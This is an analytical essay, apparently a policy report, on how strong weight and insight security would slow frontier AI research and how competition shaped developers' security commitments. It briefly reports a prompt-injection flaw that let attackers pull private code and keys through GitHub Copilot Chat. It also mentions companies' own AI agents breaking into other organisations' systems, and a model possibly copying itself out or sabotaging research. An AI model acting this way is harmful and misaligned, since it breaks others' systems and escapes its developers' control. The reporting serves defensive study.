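Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the developer wants a theft through the connection to take at least a year. The connection would have to be limited to about 63 kilobytes per second, or about 16,000 tokens of text per second at roughly four bytes per token. If an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks by itself, writes 50 tokens per second, the connection could carry the output of about 320 agents. Compression would allow several times more, but a developer with tens of thousands of agents would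 still have to keep most of their output inside the enclave.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data out of the enclave. The enclave could remove a model's intermediate reasoning and release only the answer, or combine many results into a few figures. A capable model inside could also send out a short research plan for less capable models on the wider network to carry out. Each method withholds detail that a researcher may need to find out why an experiment went wrong.

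The limit causes more trouble for training across several sites. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and the draft allows no direct network link between enclaves, so large transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. Training one model in several data centres at once normally requires them to exchange data continually, and the draft says this may be infeasible under its rules. One alternative, which it calls speculative, is for the sites to work separately and exchange their updates by courier once a day. The draft also leaves open whether encryption could make a long-distance link safe enough. If it cannot, a developer may need a single site large enough for its biggest training run, or have to settle for a smaller run.

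#### Two-person approval

If sensitive operations need approval from two people, a state cannot take the weights by recruiting one employee or stealing one password. But staff then have to wait for the second person, and the delay is worst when a training run fails at night and expensive chips sit idle. For operations on the weights, one of the two must come from the small group with the highest staff clearance. Two people with that clearance must also be present whenever anyone works unescorted in a protected area. Everyone else needs an escort, including a technician replacing a broken part.

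The draft lets the developer decide which operations need two approvals, and that choice largely determines how much the rule slows research. Most researchers will rarely need the approvals if the rule covers only moving the weights or changing the encryption keys, but they will need them daily if it covers every experiment that uses the weights.

#### Reviewed software

Someone who can run their own program next to the weights may be able to copy them or hide them in harmless-looking output. The draft therefore allows only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed to run in an enclave. It also bans interactive coding there, in which a researcher types a command, looks at the result and decides on the next command. This is a natural way to explore what goes on inside a model. If testing and signing took an hour, a researcher who now tries twenty small changes in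 a working day, each depending on the last, could try at most eight.

Under the proposal, the strictest rules apply only inside the enclaves, which is meant to preserve productivity. On the wider network, researchers and AI models can run code that humans have not fully reviewed, if it runs on confined machines with limited privileges. Experiments on small or older models could continue much as before. Work that needs direct access to the newest weights would slow down most, and that work may well matter most to the developer's market position.

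#### Vetted staff

Vetting makes it harder for a state to plant a job candidate or recruit an employee with debts. The draft assigns every position to one of five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the developer screens them again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth, they must accept restrictions on what they do after they leave.

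A developer that follows these rules can no longer let a specialist work on its newest model the week she is hired, although the draft allows provisional access under extra safeguards. The benefit is also uncertain. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a top-priority state operation without government help. They have not settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in states such as California.

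#### Trusted hardware and buildings

The protected areas follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, sound insulation, shielding against stray radio signals, and usually no windows. People enter through two interlocking doors designed to stop anyone from following a colleague in. These measures protect against listening devices, telescopes and intruders, but they also rule out mobile phones, wireless headsets and video calls. People can use the isolated network only from inside such a room, so they cannot work on it from home.

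The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about shielding and soundproofing. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much shielding the computer racks need.

The draft also requires AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer they are installed in. Each chip checks that its code carries a valid signature, encrypts what it sends to other chips, and decrypts the weights only internally. Once the chips are in place, most researchers can ignore them, though those who write new low-level code may need the developer's approval before the chips will run it. Getting suitable chips is the harder problem. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely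 on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and the makers of commercial chips do not claim to defend against physical attacks.

### What has to start years ahead

Thiergart and colleagues focused their first draft mainly on measures that take years to prepare. Radio shielding and soundproofing belong in a building's original design. A chip maker has to include security features before it finishes a chip's design, so a developer that asks for them later must wait for another generation of chips. A vetting programme needs trained staff, legal advice and perhaps an agreement with the government. A developer that started preparing only when its models were dangerous enough to need SL5 would be years late.

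One solution is to prepare early but apply the restrictions late. A developer would construct the buildings, order the chips and set up the vetting programme in advance, so that it could switch to Security Level 5 (SL5) within six months of deciding to. Until then, its researchers would keep most of their freedom. This is the most promising of the proposed ways to save research time because it confines the heaviest restrictions to the period when they are needed. However, a state may already have planted an employee or copied valuable methods before the switch. The developer might also pay for buildings it never needs. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach SL5 because he sees threats to American AI systems from both state hackers and weaker attackers whom AI will make more capable.

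Protection against criminals takes far less time to set up than protection against a state. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) contains 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insider threats. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them for developers to introduce step by step within six to 12 months.

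The SL5 draft lists only 43 controls for stopping a state, compared with 262 for stopping criminals, because it covers only measures with long lead times. It expects SL5 to need most of the controls in existing high-security standards as well. The time needed to reach each level is a more useful comparison. A shortage of suitable chips or buildings could explain why a developer still lacks SL5 a year from now, but it would hardly explain a lack of SL3. SL3 would not reliably stop a state, but its defences against insiders would make some of a state's usual methods harder.

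### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

A developer can lock its weights in an enclave and let most of its staff work outside, but it cannot do the same with algorithmic insights, because researchers need them to think about their work. In a July 2026 report for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of them taken from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six they added include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, learning secrets from former employees and drawing out a researcher in friendly conversation, any of which might give a thief a good idea but would not give him terabytes of weights.

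The report defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Twenty experts helped develop the levels through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, written assessments and interviews. The report's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee access only to the information her task requires.

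They illustrate it with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data for a frontier developer. Another team has found a training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors use. Dr Chen wants to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data, so her team can decide which data to collect next.

| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an attacker who took over her account could read |
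|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can see | The full recipe |
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files | Any team's files |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's files and the summary |
| ISL3 | A researcher with access to the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, but unusual requests to other teams raise an alarm |
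| ISL4 | Two authorised people also approve the transfer, and the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies her copy | The same, but software tracks the summary and blocks unauthorised copying |
| ISL5 | An office forwards her request to people whose names she does not know. A security officer reviews their summary, and two people bring it over on a removable device | The same, with no network connection to the other team |

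The table shows why security specialists like compartments. Up to ISL1, a single stolen password can expose the recipe, while at ISL5 a state would need a separate operation against each compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how long Dr Chen waits for an answer at each level. The wait might be minutes with no protection and days at ISL5, and the answer may lead to another question that has to go through the same process.

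Apart from this delay, compartments at the higher levels mean that Dr Chen learns only what she thought to ask about. If she could read the whole recipe, she might find a mistake in it or a solution to another of her problems. Unless someone tells her, she may also spend a month on an approach that has already failed for the other team. These losses are hard to measure because neither team knows what it missed.

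Strict security also makes it harder to recruit and keep researchers. AI researchers are used to open discussion, conferences and publication. At ISL4, they must submit papers and blog posts that touch on sensitive work for review, report relationships that an adversary could exploit, get approval to travel abroad, and be screened when they leave a secure workspace. ISL5 rules out remote work and may require some of them to live on site. It also limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by one country, so an American company might have to withhold them from foreign researchers it already employs. Some researchers would presumably prefer a competitor with fewer rules, and a developer that lost a leading researcher this way would lose her future ideas and the time it took to replace her.

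The experts in the study mostly agreed that the threat called for the higher security levels and that reaching them would be very disruptive. They disagreed about whether a particular company's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

#### When AI agents do the research

A coding assistant is more useful if it can search all of a company's code, but that access can defeat the compartments, because the assistant's suggestions may contain methods from files its user isn't permitted to open. Outsiders can exploit such access too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recount that in 2025 researchers found a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant, that let attackers extract source code and access keys from private projects by feeding the assistant malicious instructions.

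A developer could give each compartment its own agent, which would see only that compartment's code. The agent then could not discover that another team had already solved its problem, and the developer would lose much of the benefit of an assistant that has read everything. If one agent had access to every compartment instead, a state could reach them all by compromising that agent. ISL4 also forbids coding assistants that run on another company's servers. This rule hinders frontier developers less than other firms because they can use their own models.

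Agents could also reduce some of the delays. An agent working inside the recipe team's compartment could write Dr Chen's summary in minutes, though a person might still have to check that it revealed nothing secret. If agents come to do most of the research, rules about travel and remote work would affect less of it, and limits on code and data would matter more.

### What a 10 percent slowdown would cost

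Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much SL5 or ISL5 would slow a frontier developer. Thiergart and colleagues give no productivity figure, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the burdens without measuring them. Ladish guesses that SL5 would take a third of a developer's budget, but the loss of speed could be larger or smaller than that.

Suppose, for illustration, that strong security slows research by 10 percent. In a year, the developer would do the work it could otherwise have done in 10.8 months, a loss of 1.2 months. After 16 months, it would have lost 1.6 months, or about seven weeks.

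The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index of AI capabilities. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a model stayed at the top of that index for a median of about seven weeks. A developer that slowed down by 10 percent while its rivals did not would lose that much time in 16 months.

| Assumed slowdown | Research time lost per year | Time until seven weeks are lost |
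|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1 week | 6 years 8 months |
| 5 percent | 2.6 weeks | 2 years 8 months |
| 10 percent | 5.2 weeks | 1 year 4 months |
| 30 percent | 15.6 weeks | 5 months |

The comparison gives only a sense of scale. A model's time at the top is not the same as its developer's lead, since the next model at the top may come from the same company. The calculation also treats all research as equally important and simply adds up the lost weeks. If each model helps build the next, delaying one also delays the tools for building its successor, and the loss could grow faster than this sum suggests.

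Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks in late 2026, which provides a rough check on the assumed slowdown. Six weeks is 11.5 percent of a year, so one such delay every year would slow research by about the assumed amount if all research stopped in the meantime. Some research presumably continued, because researchers can run smaller experiments and improve existing models while they wait. But the six weeks do not include the time lost each day to stricter rules afterwards.

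The same 10 percent slowdown matters less to the lead of six to twelve months over China that Amodei claims. If Chinese developers kept up their pace and an American company slowed down by 10 percent, a six-month lead would last five years, whereas theft of the newest weights could end it in a day. Slower research therefore threatens a company's position among its close American rivals much more than its lead over China.

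### Engineers moved and work paused in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI gave up other work for security in the summer of 2026. Anthropic wrote in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Reuters reported, citing a single source, that OpenAI made a similar move with a quarter of its production engineers. In August, OpenAI also paused any work on Astra, then an unreleased model, that did not meet its new security requirements.

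These decisions followed incidents in which the companies' own AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. They show how much security work can slow research, but because they were not a response to foreign spies, they are little evidence of how much either company would give up to keep spies out. Some of the work may still help against spies, since Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against a model that tries to copy itself out of the company to overlap substantially with defences against states.

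The figures don't measure how much research slowed down. The 150 people at Anthropic were product engineers, so moving them delayed new features and services more directly than experiments. Some of them went to work on reliability and privacy. A quarter of the production engineers is a large share of that group, but a smaller share of the company. The Astra pause affected work on a new model more directly, but only the part of that work that didn't meet the requirements.

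### Cheap measures and research time saved

Many useful security measures take up hardly any research time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider ISL1 and ISL2 a minimal burden and think that most frontier developers may already have many of the measures these levels require. The measures include two-factor authentication, encrypted disks, security training and a procedure for closing the accounts of people who leave. At ISL2, a team also stops sharing sensitive research with people who don't need it, which hardly affects their work. The burden becomes noticeable at ISL3, where researchers may no longer use their own devices or USB drives and the company restricts copying and screenshots.

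Some measures against states also cost mainly money. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Researchers don't need to know that the second device exists. The same is largely true of tamper-proof chips and shielded racks once installed. A developer that refuses such measures cannot easily justify that by citing lost research time.

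Security can also save research time. An attacker who secretly altered training data or code could ruin months of work, and checks for such tampering may also catch a researcher's own mistake before it spoils an expensive training run. A serious break-in can stop research while the company investigates, replaces its passwords and rebuilds its systems. The pauses of 2026 had a different cause, but they show that an urgent security problem can halt work a company wanted to continue.

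As an invented example, suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance each year of an incident that stops its research for two months. The expected loss is 0.2 months a year, or about 1.7 percent of its research time. Security measures that removed this risk but slowed research by 1 percent would leave the developer slightly faster on average. If they slowed research by 10 percent, they would save only about a sixth of the research time they used up, and the developer would need some other reason to adopt them.

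## What does competition do to security commitments?

If all frontier developers accepted the same delay to strengthen security, none would fall behind the others. But a developer that slowed down alone could lose customers, researchers and investors to its rivals. Each company may therefore refuse strong security even if all of them would prefer that everyone had it.

### A game with two companies

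In a hypothetical example, two developers share a market worth 100. If they work at the same speed, each gets 50. Strong security slows research, so a developer that adopts it alone gets 40 and its rival gets 60. Weak security costs a developer an expected 5 through theft, and for simplicity, strong security is assumed to eliminate that loss. The table shows one developer's result for each combination.

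| | Rival has weak security | Rival has strong security |
|---|---|---|
| Company has weak security | 45 | 55 |
| Company has strong security | 40 | 50 |

The company gets 5 more with weak security than with strong security, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both choose weak security and get 45 each, when they would have got 50 each if both had chosen strong security. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does best by not contributing, although all would be better off if all contributed. The two-party version is the prisoner's dilemma.

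The outcome depends on how much a company loses by having weak security. If that loss is c, a company with weak security gets 50 − c when its rival's security is also weak and 60 − c when its rival's is strong. With strong security, it would get 40 and 50 respectively. Whatever the rival does, weak security is therefore better if c is below 10, and strong security is better if c is above 10, in which case the dilemma disappears. The threshold is 10 because that is the market share a company loses by being slower. If customers cared less about having the newest model and the split were 54 to 46, the threshold would be 4, and both companies would choose strong security even if c were only 5.

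These sums leave out most of other people's losses, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose each company with weak security also exposes outsiders to an expected loss of 30. If one company switched to strong security and its rival did not, society would gain 35, with 30 going to outsiders and 5 coming from avoided theft. The company would lose 5, because it would gain 5 from avoided theft but lose 10 of its market to its rival.

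The example assumes the market stays the same size when everyone slows down. If it shrank to 90, two companies with strong security would get 45 each. That is no more than they would get with weak security, so they would have no commercial reason to want an agreement.

It also treats the choice as a single decision, but companies compete year after year and can retaliate. Suppose each company keeps strong security until it catches the other cheating, then drops it for good. A cheat gains 5 a year until its rival notices and loses 5 a year from then on. If a company values each year's profit at 80 percent of the previous year's, cheating is unprofitable as long as the rival would notice within three years. The threat of retaliation deters a company much less if it expects the race to be over in two years.

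AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, points out that a company cannot simply demonstrate its level of security even if it wants to. Its competitors will reasonably worry that it is cutting corners, which gives them a reason to cut corners too.

### When a thief can rob a rival instead

In the calculation for society, each theft does separate harm. But if the two companies have similar models, a thief who has one gains little from stealing the other, so strong security at one company protects society less while the other is easy to steal from.

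The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described this kind of problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003). In one of their examples, an airline screens its own passengers' bags but also accepts bags transferred from other airlines. A bomb can reach its planes in a bag that another airline failed to screen, so the airline gains less from its own screening when the others screen less carefully. In some cases there are two stable outcomes, one in which every company invests in security and one in which none does.

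The theft of a rival's model weights does not directly damage a careful company, but it can expose the public to as much harm as a theft from the careful company would. Suppose that five developers have equally capable models, that a state tries to steal the weights from each of them, and that one successful theft does as much harm as five. As in an earlier example, each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success against weak security and a 10 percent chance against strong security.

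| Companies with strong security | Chance of at least one theft | Reduction from the latest company to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.9% | |
| 1 | 94.4% | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 89.9% | 4.5 points |
| 3 | 81.8% | 8.1 points |
| 4 | 67.2% | 14.6 points |
| 5 | 41.0% | 26.2 points |

Suppose a theft would cost society $200 billion and strong security costs each of five companies $5 billion. The first company to adopt it lowers society's expected loss by $5 billion, exactly what it spends. If all five adopted it, they would lower the expected loss by about $112 billion for $25 billion. A single company that refuses is therefore not clearly underinvesting, given what the others do, but the industry as a whole is underinvesting badly. Judging whether a company underinvests in security therefore requires looking at its competitors' security too.

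The effect is smaller if one developer is well ahead, because a state that steals from another developer gets older capabilities. It is larger if the state picks the easiest target, and the first four companies' defences might then achieve almost nothing. Publishing the weights of a comparable model has the same effect as having no defences.

### Aschenbrenner's 10 percent

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had written a memo about the company's security in 2023, applied the commons argument to countries. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that security measures that slow research by 10 percent might hurt one lab competing with others, but that the United States would be better off if every lab accepted them. He argued that the country would then keep its "90%-speed" progress as an advantage over China, whereas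 without the measures China would immediately steal everything and the United States would have no advantage.

The 90 percent figure is right only if Chinese developers make no progress. If they advance at half the speed American developers would reach without the slowdown, the American lead grows by 0.4 years every year instead of 0.5, so the United States keeps 80 percent of the growth in its lead. If they advance at 80 percent of that speed, it keeps half. At 90 percent, the lead stops growing. If they match that speed, the lead shrinks slowly, and a six-month lead would last five years, as calculated earlier.

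The assumption that poor security would leave no American lead is also extreme, because a stolen method is not yet a working model and some American methods would stay secret anyway. But Aschenbrenner's conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption. If Chinese developers made no progress of their own and strong security stopped all leaks, a 10 percent slowdown would be worth accepting if more than 10 percent of American progress would otherwise leak. If strong security stopped only half of the leaks, that threshold would rise to about 18 percent.

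Aschenbrenner also estimates that American algorithmic secrets, if the labs can protect them, could be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. He assumes that better methods roughly triple efficiency each year, with further gains on top. At that rate, a factor of 10 is about two years of progress and a factor of 100 is about four. The lead of six to twelve months that Amodei claimed in late 2026 would be worth only a factor of about two to three. Perhaps the larger lead never appeared because the secrets leaked, as Aschenbrenner predicted they would within 12 to 24 months. Chinese developers may also have found the same methods themselves, or learned from publications and distillation. The size of the lead is consistent with any of these explanations.

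The weakest figure is the 10 percent, for which he gives no source. His list of measures against a determined state includes isolated data centres, several people's approval to run any code, and secure rooms for all research staff. These could easily slow research by more than a tenth. He also cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them, if it made the theft its top priority. Only something like a government project would bring the probability of theft down to single digits. So developers may be weighing a slowdown of more than 10 percent against a smaller gain in safety than he suggests.

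Aschenbrenner has another answer to the complaint that security slows labs down. He expects the US government to impose strict security eventually, and he thinks labs that build it up gradually will lose less research time than labs that have to do it all at once. If he is right, companies can postpone some of the slowdown but not avoid it. The long lead times for buildings, chips and vetting support his view.

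#### From one country's interest to everyone's

The social loss from a theft includes losses to people in every country, whereas Aschenbrenner's comparison is about the United States. The social loss can differ from the US loss because some of what the United States would lose, such as sales to cheaper Chinese models, would be a gain for people elsewhere.

Some of his other arguments do concern people everywhere, such as the danger that terrorists or reckless governments could steal a model. He also argues that a lead of one to two years would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one to two months would not. The longer lead benefits everyone only if the leading companies use the time for safety, and a lead by itself doesn't make them do so. These benefits also have to be weighed against the harm to customers around the world of getting useful AI later, which his comparison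 leaves out.

The essay establishes that a company's competitive loss is a poor measure of what security costs society, because no value is destroyed when one American company takes customers from another. Whether the cost to society is small enough depends on the size of the slowdown, which is unknown.

### How Anthropic's security promises changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest documented case of a developer changing its security commitments on the grounds that others might not match them. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-3 is not equivalent to RAND's similarly named security level, SL3, and covers misuse by customers as well as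 theft.

#### State attackers in 2024 and 2025

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy clarified which attackers the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) includes hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with similar resources. Anthropic's changelogs for its two 2025 revisions list no changes concerning outside attackers, so this exclusion probably dates from 2024 or earlier.

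Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm. That is plausible for chemical weapons, which a capable state can make without a model's help. But a state might also want the weights to catch up with American developers, which Anthropic did not take into account.

Anthropic planned for its ASL-4 standard to guard against weight theft by "state-level adversaries". It said it would require at least this standard for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and expected to need it for one that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It left the details of ASL-4 for later. The ASL-3 standard was more concrete and included an estimate that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security or closely related tasks.

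Even then, the promise depended on what competitors did. Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that the 2023 policy had a much narrower exception for an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened it.

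#### The late exception for insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, and the company activated its ASL-3 protections later that month. The revision reduced the range of insiders the standard had to stop. The earlier policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not they worked for a state.

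The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because Anthropic defined it by access rather than skill. It means anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access, but those with it are the people a foreign intelligence service would most like to recruit, and RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminals.

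Anthropic argued that the change hardly affected the risk. It said the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that they were more likely to do so by finding a trick that defeats the safeguards than by stealing the weights. It added that few employees were capable of theft. For models that could automate AI research, its main worry at the lower of its two thresholds was sabotage by the AI itself.

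AI Lab Watch thinks the exception probably covers many employees, and that anyone who hacks one of them can use the same access. It presumes Anthropic changed the standard because the company had to meet it and could not meet the old version. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the later rewrite of the policy, offers some support for this. He recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that staff disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it aimed to stop even skilled technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less. He does not say that this is why the text changed. Whatever the reason, a standard that a company can narrow in the month it takes effect puts little pressure on the company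 to improve.

#### Version 3.0 and the two lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the previous policy on 24 February and attributed the change to a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer do their safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

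The new policy therefore lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears only in the industry list, for models that could help develop novel biological or chemical weapons and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry list unilaterally.

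In the announcement, Anthropic gave two other reasons: tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model had become dangerous, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic also cited RAND's 2024 finding that SL5 was not yet possible.

RAND's finding that no company could have promised protection against a state's top-priority operations applies to SL5. The standard that Anthropic moved to the industry list is roughly SL4, one level lower, and the finding doesn't show that companies couldn't have met it.

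#### The commitments as of July 2026

Four revisions followed within five months, and none restored the promise of security against states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could automate AI research, the company also plans "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It will keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees. The policy does not commit Anthropic to reach any specific level of protection against states unilaterally.

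Anthropic tied some of its promises to its competitors' behaviour. It will delay its work if it has a model that can automate AI research, is clearly ahead of everyone else, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it has to catch up with them. If only one competitor has a better measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay its work.

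These conditions are hard to meet. Anthropic would need strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and it concedes it will often lack the information. A single company that was careless, or that kept its security secret, would be enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others.

Anthropic's promise about being clearly ahead implies that it would accept a delay for safety if no one were close behind, so by the company's own account competition is the obstacle. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Its six-week delay in late 2026 shows that it can still stop for security after dropping the general promise to do so.

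### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Karnofsky defends the change partly on practical grounds. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the thresholds for protection against states within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thinks it would be a mistake for Anthropic to do either alone.

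He also says that staff at Anthropic felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model had not crossed one of these lines, or that the safeguards were on track, because the old policy would otherwise have required a very damaging pause. Karnofsky doesn't believe they made any unreasonable calls, but his account is still important evidence because he had little to gain by admitting to the pressure. It suggests that competition can weaken a strict commitment before anyone changes its wording, because the company itself decides whether the conditions apply.

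Karnofsky believes the policy increased Anthropic's effort on security, especially on limiting how much data can leave its systems. But he worries that the focus on model weights led the company to underinvest in less glamorous measures that protect against many kinds of attack. So a public commitment can increase total spending on security but misdirect some of it.

Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity instead of becoming more cautious themselves. Suppose, for example, that the second company in the invented game believes weak security does it no harm. It gets 50 whether both are weak or both are strong, so it gains nothing from an agreement, and it would gain 10 by being the only one to break it. If real competitors think like this, a good example from Anthropic won't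 persuade them, and only a change in their own incentives will.

His argument is strong against a promise to pause, but it does less to justify dropping the company's other commitments. A competitor's carelessness is no reason for a rich company to skip measures that hardly slow research. Williams and Freund similarly suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a promise would not have required it to stop training.

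They were somewhat negative about the new policy at first, mostly because it dropped the pause, but became more positive after studying it. Anthropic kept all its existing protections, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise it would probably have broken. They accept that the collective action problem is real, and argue that by the same logic Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without also publishing more about their risks, which Anthropic now does.

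Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under its new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. In a repeated version of the two-company game, companies that copy each other will stay at the level where they both started, whether strong or weak. If every developer adopted the new approach, each could wait indefinitely for the others, and something outside the policies would have to prompt one of them to strengthen its safeguards first.

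Anthropic also lost some trust by making the change. A critic who commented on Karnofsky's post recalls employees repeatedly describing the policy as binding and saying that the company aimed to be secure against state-backed hackers and would otherwise pause. The critic also recalls telling them that such security was unachievable. These are one person's recollections, but Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding commitment. Trust matters because an agreement between competitors works only if each believes the others.

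Before the rewrite, AI Lab Watch predicted that companies would probably abandon their security plans because strong security is so costly. It wanted developers to prepare to switch on SL5 quickly and to state publicly what level of security would be appropriate if they had no competitors. Version 3.0 partly does the second, since it lists the security Anthropic thinks everyone in the industry should have. But the list stops at about SL4, which AI Lab Watch considers very inadequate for AI that can greatly speed up research.

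### What other developers promise

Like Anthropic, other developers made their commitments conditional. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with the policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as AI Lab Watch described and quoted them before February 2026.

| Developer | Attackers named | Level promised | Condition on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state attacks, under ASL-3 | At least ASL-3; about SL4 only as a recommendation for the industry | Will match strong safeguards if all relevant rivals have them |
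| OpenAI | None | A "High" standard, which AI Lab Watch puts at SL2 or slightly better; a "Critical" standard to follow | May lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones |
| Google DeepMind | None directly; it refers to RAND's levels | SL2 to SL4 as recommendations, with SL4 once humans have almost no part in AI research | Adoption may depend on whether others do the same |

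OpenAI's condition is the strictest of the three. The company must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed such a model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. If every developer followed this rule, none could start a race to the bottom, because each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the competitor it was responding to. Google DeepMind's condition has no such requirement. The company treats the measures as recommendations that protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt them, which is another form of the weakest-link argument.

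In documents published in 2025, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised less, and neither committed to keeping out a foreign intelligence service. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* called for protecting its most dangerous models against hacking and theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, but did not name a class of attacker. In its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI claimed security good enough to stop motivated non-state attackers.

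Competition has also encouraged some commitments. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. Anthropic had hoped to start what it calls a "race to the top", and some developers also introduced filters like its own against requests about biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim a similar influence on how other developers protect model weights. Outsiders can test whether a model answers a dangerous question but can't easily test how well its developer guards the weights, so a company earns little credit with customers for improving its defences.

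## What do known breaches and staff warnings show?

For years, OpenAI employees warned the company's leaders and board that its security was too weak, according to a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the warnings began before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and that lax controls would let outsiders, including foreign governments, get sensitive information fairly easily. Some employees came away from these talks thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

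This is what the argument about competition predicts, but the account makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that OpenAI's defences were weak, which outsiders can partly check, for instance by breaking in. The second is that its leaders left them weak for the sake of speed. That depends on what the leaders knew and decided, and Reuters's evidence is mainly the impressions employees took from meetings. Defences can also be weak because a company has outgrown its security team or because its attackers have improved.

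Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, made the bluntest claim about motives. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense, and that they care more about moving fast than being secure, even against America's greatest adversaries. His remark is the opinion of someone who had watched such leaders at work, but it is about AI leaders in general and does not describe any particular decision.

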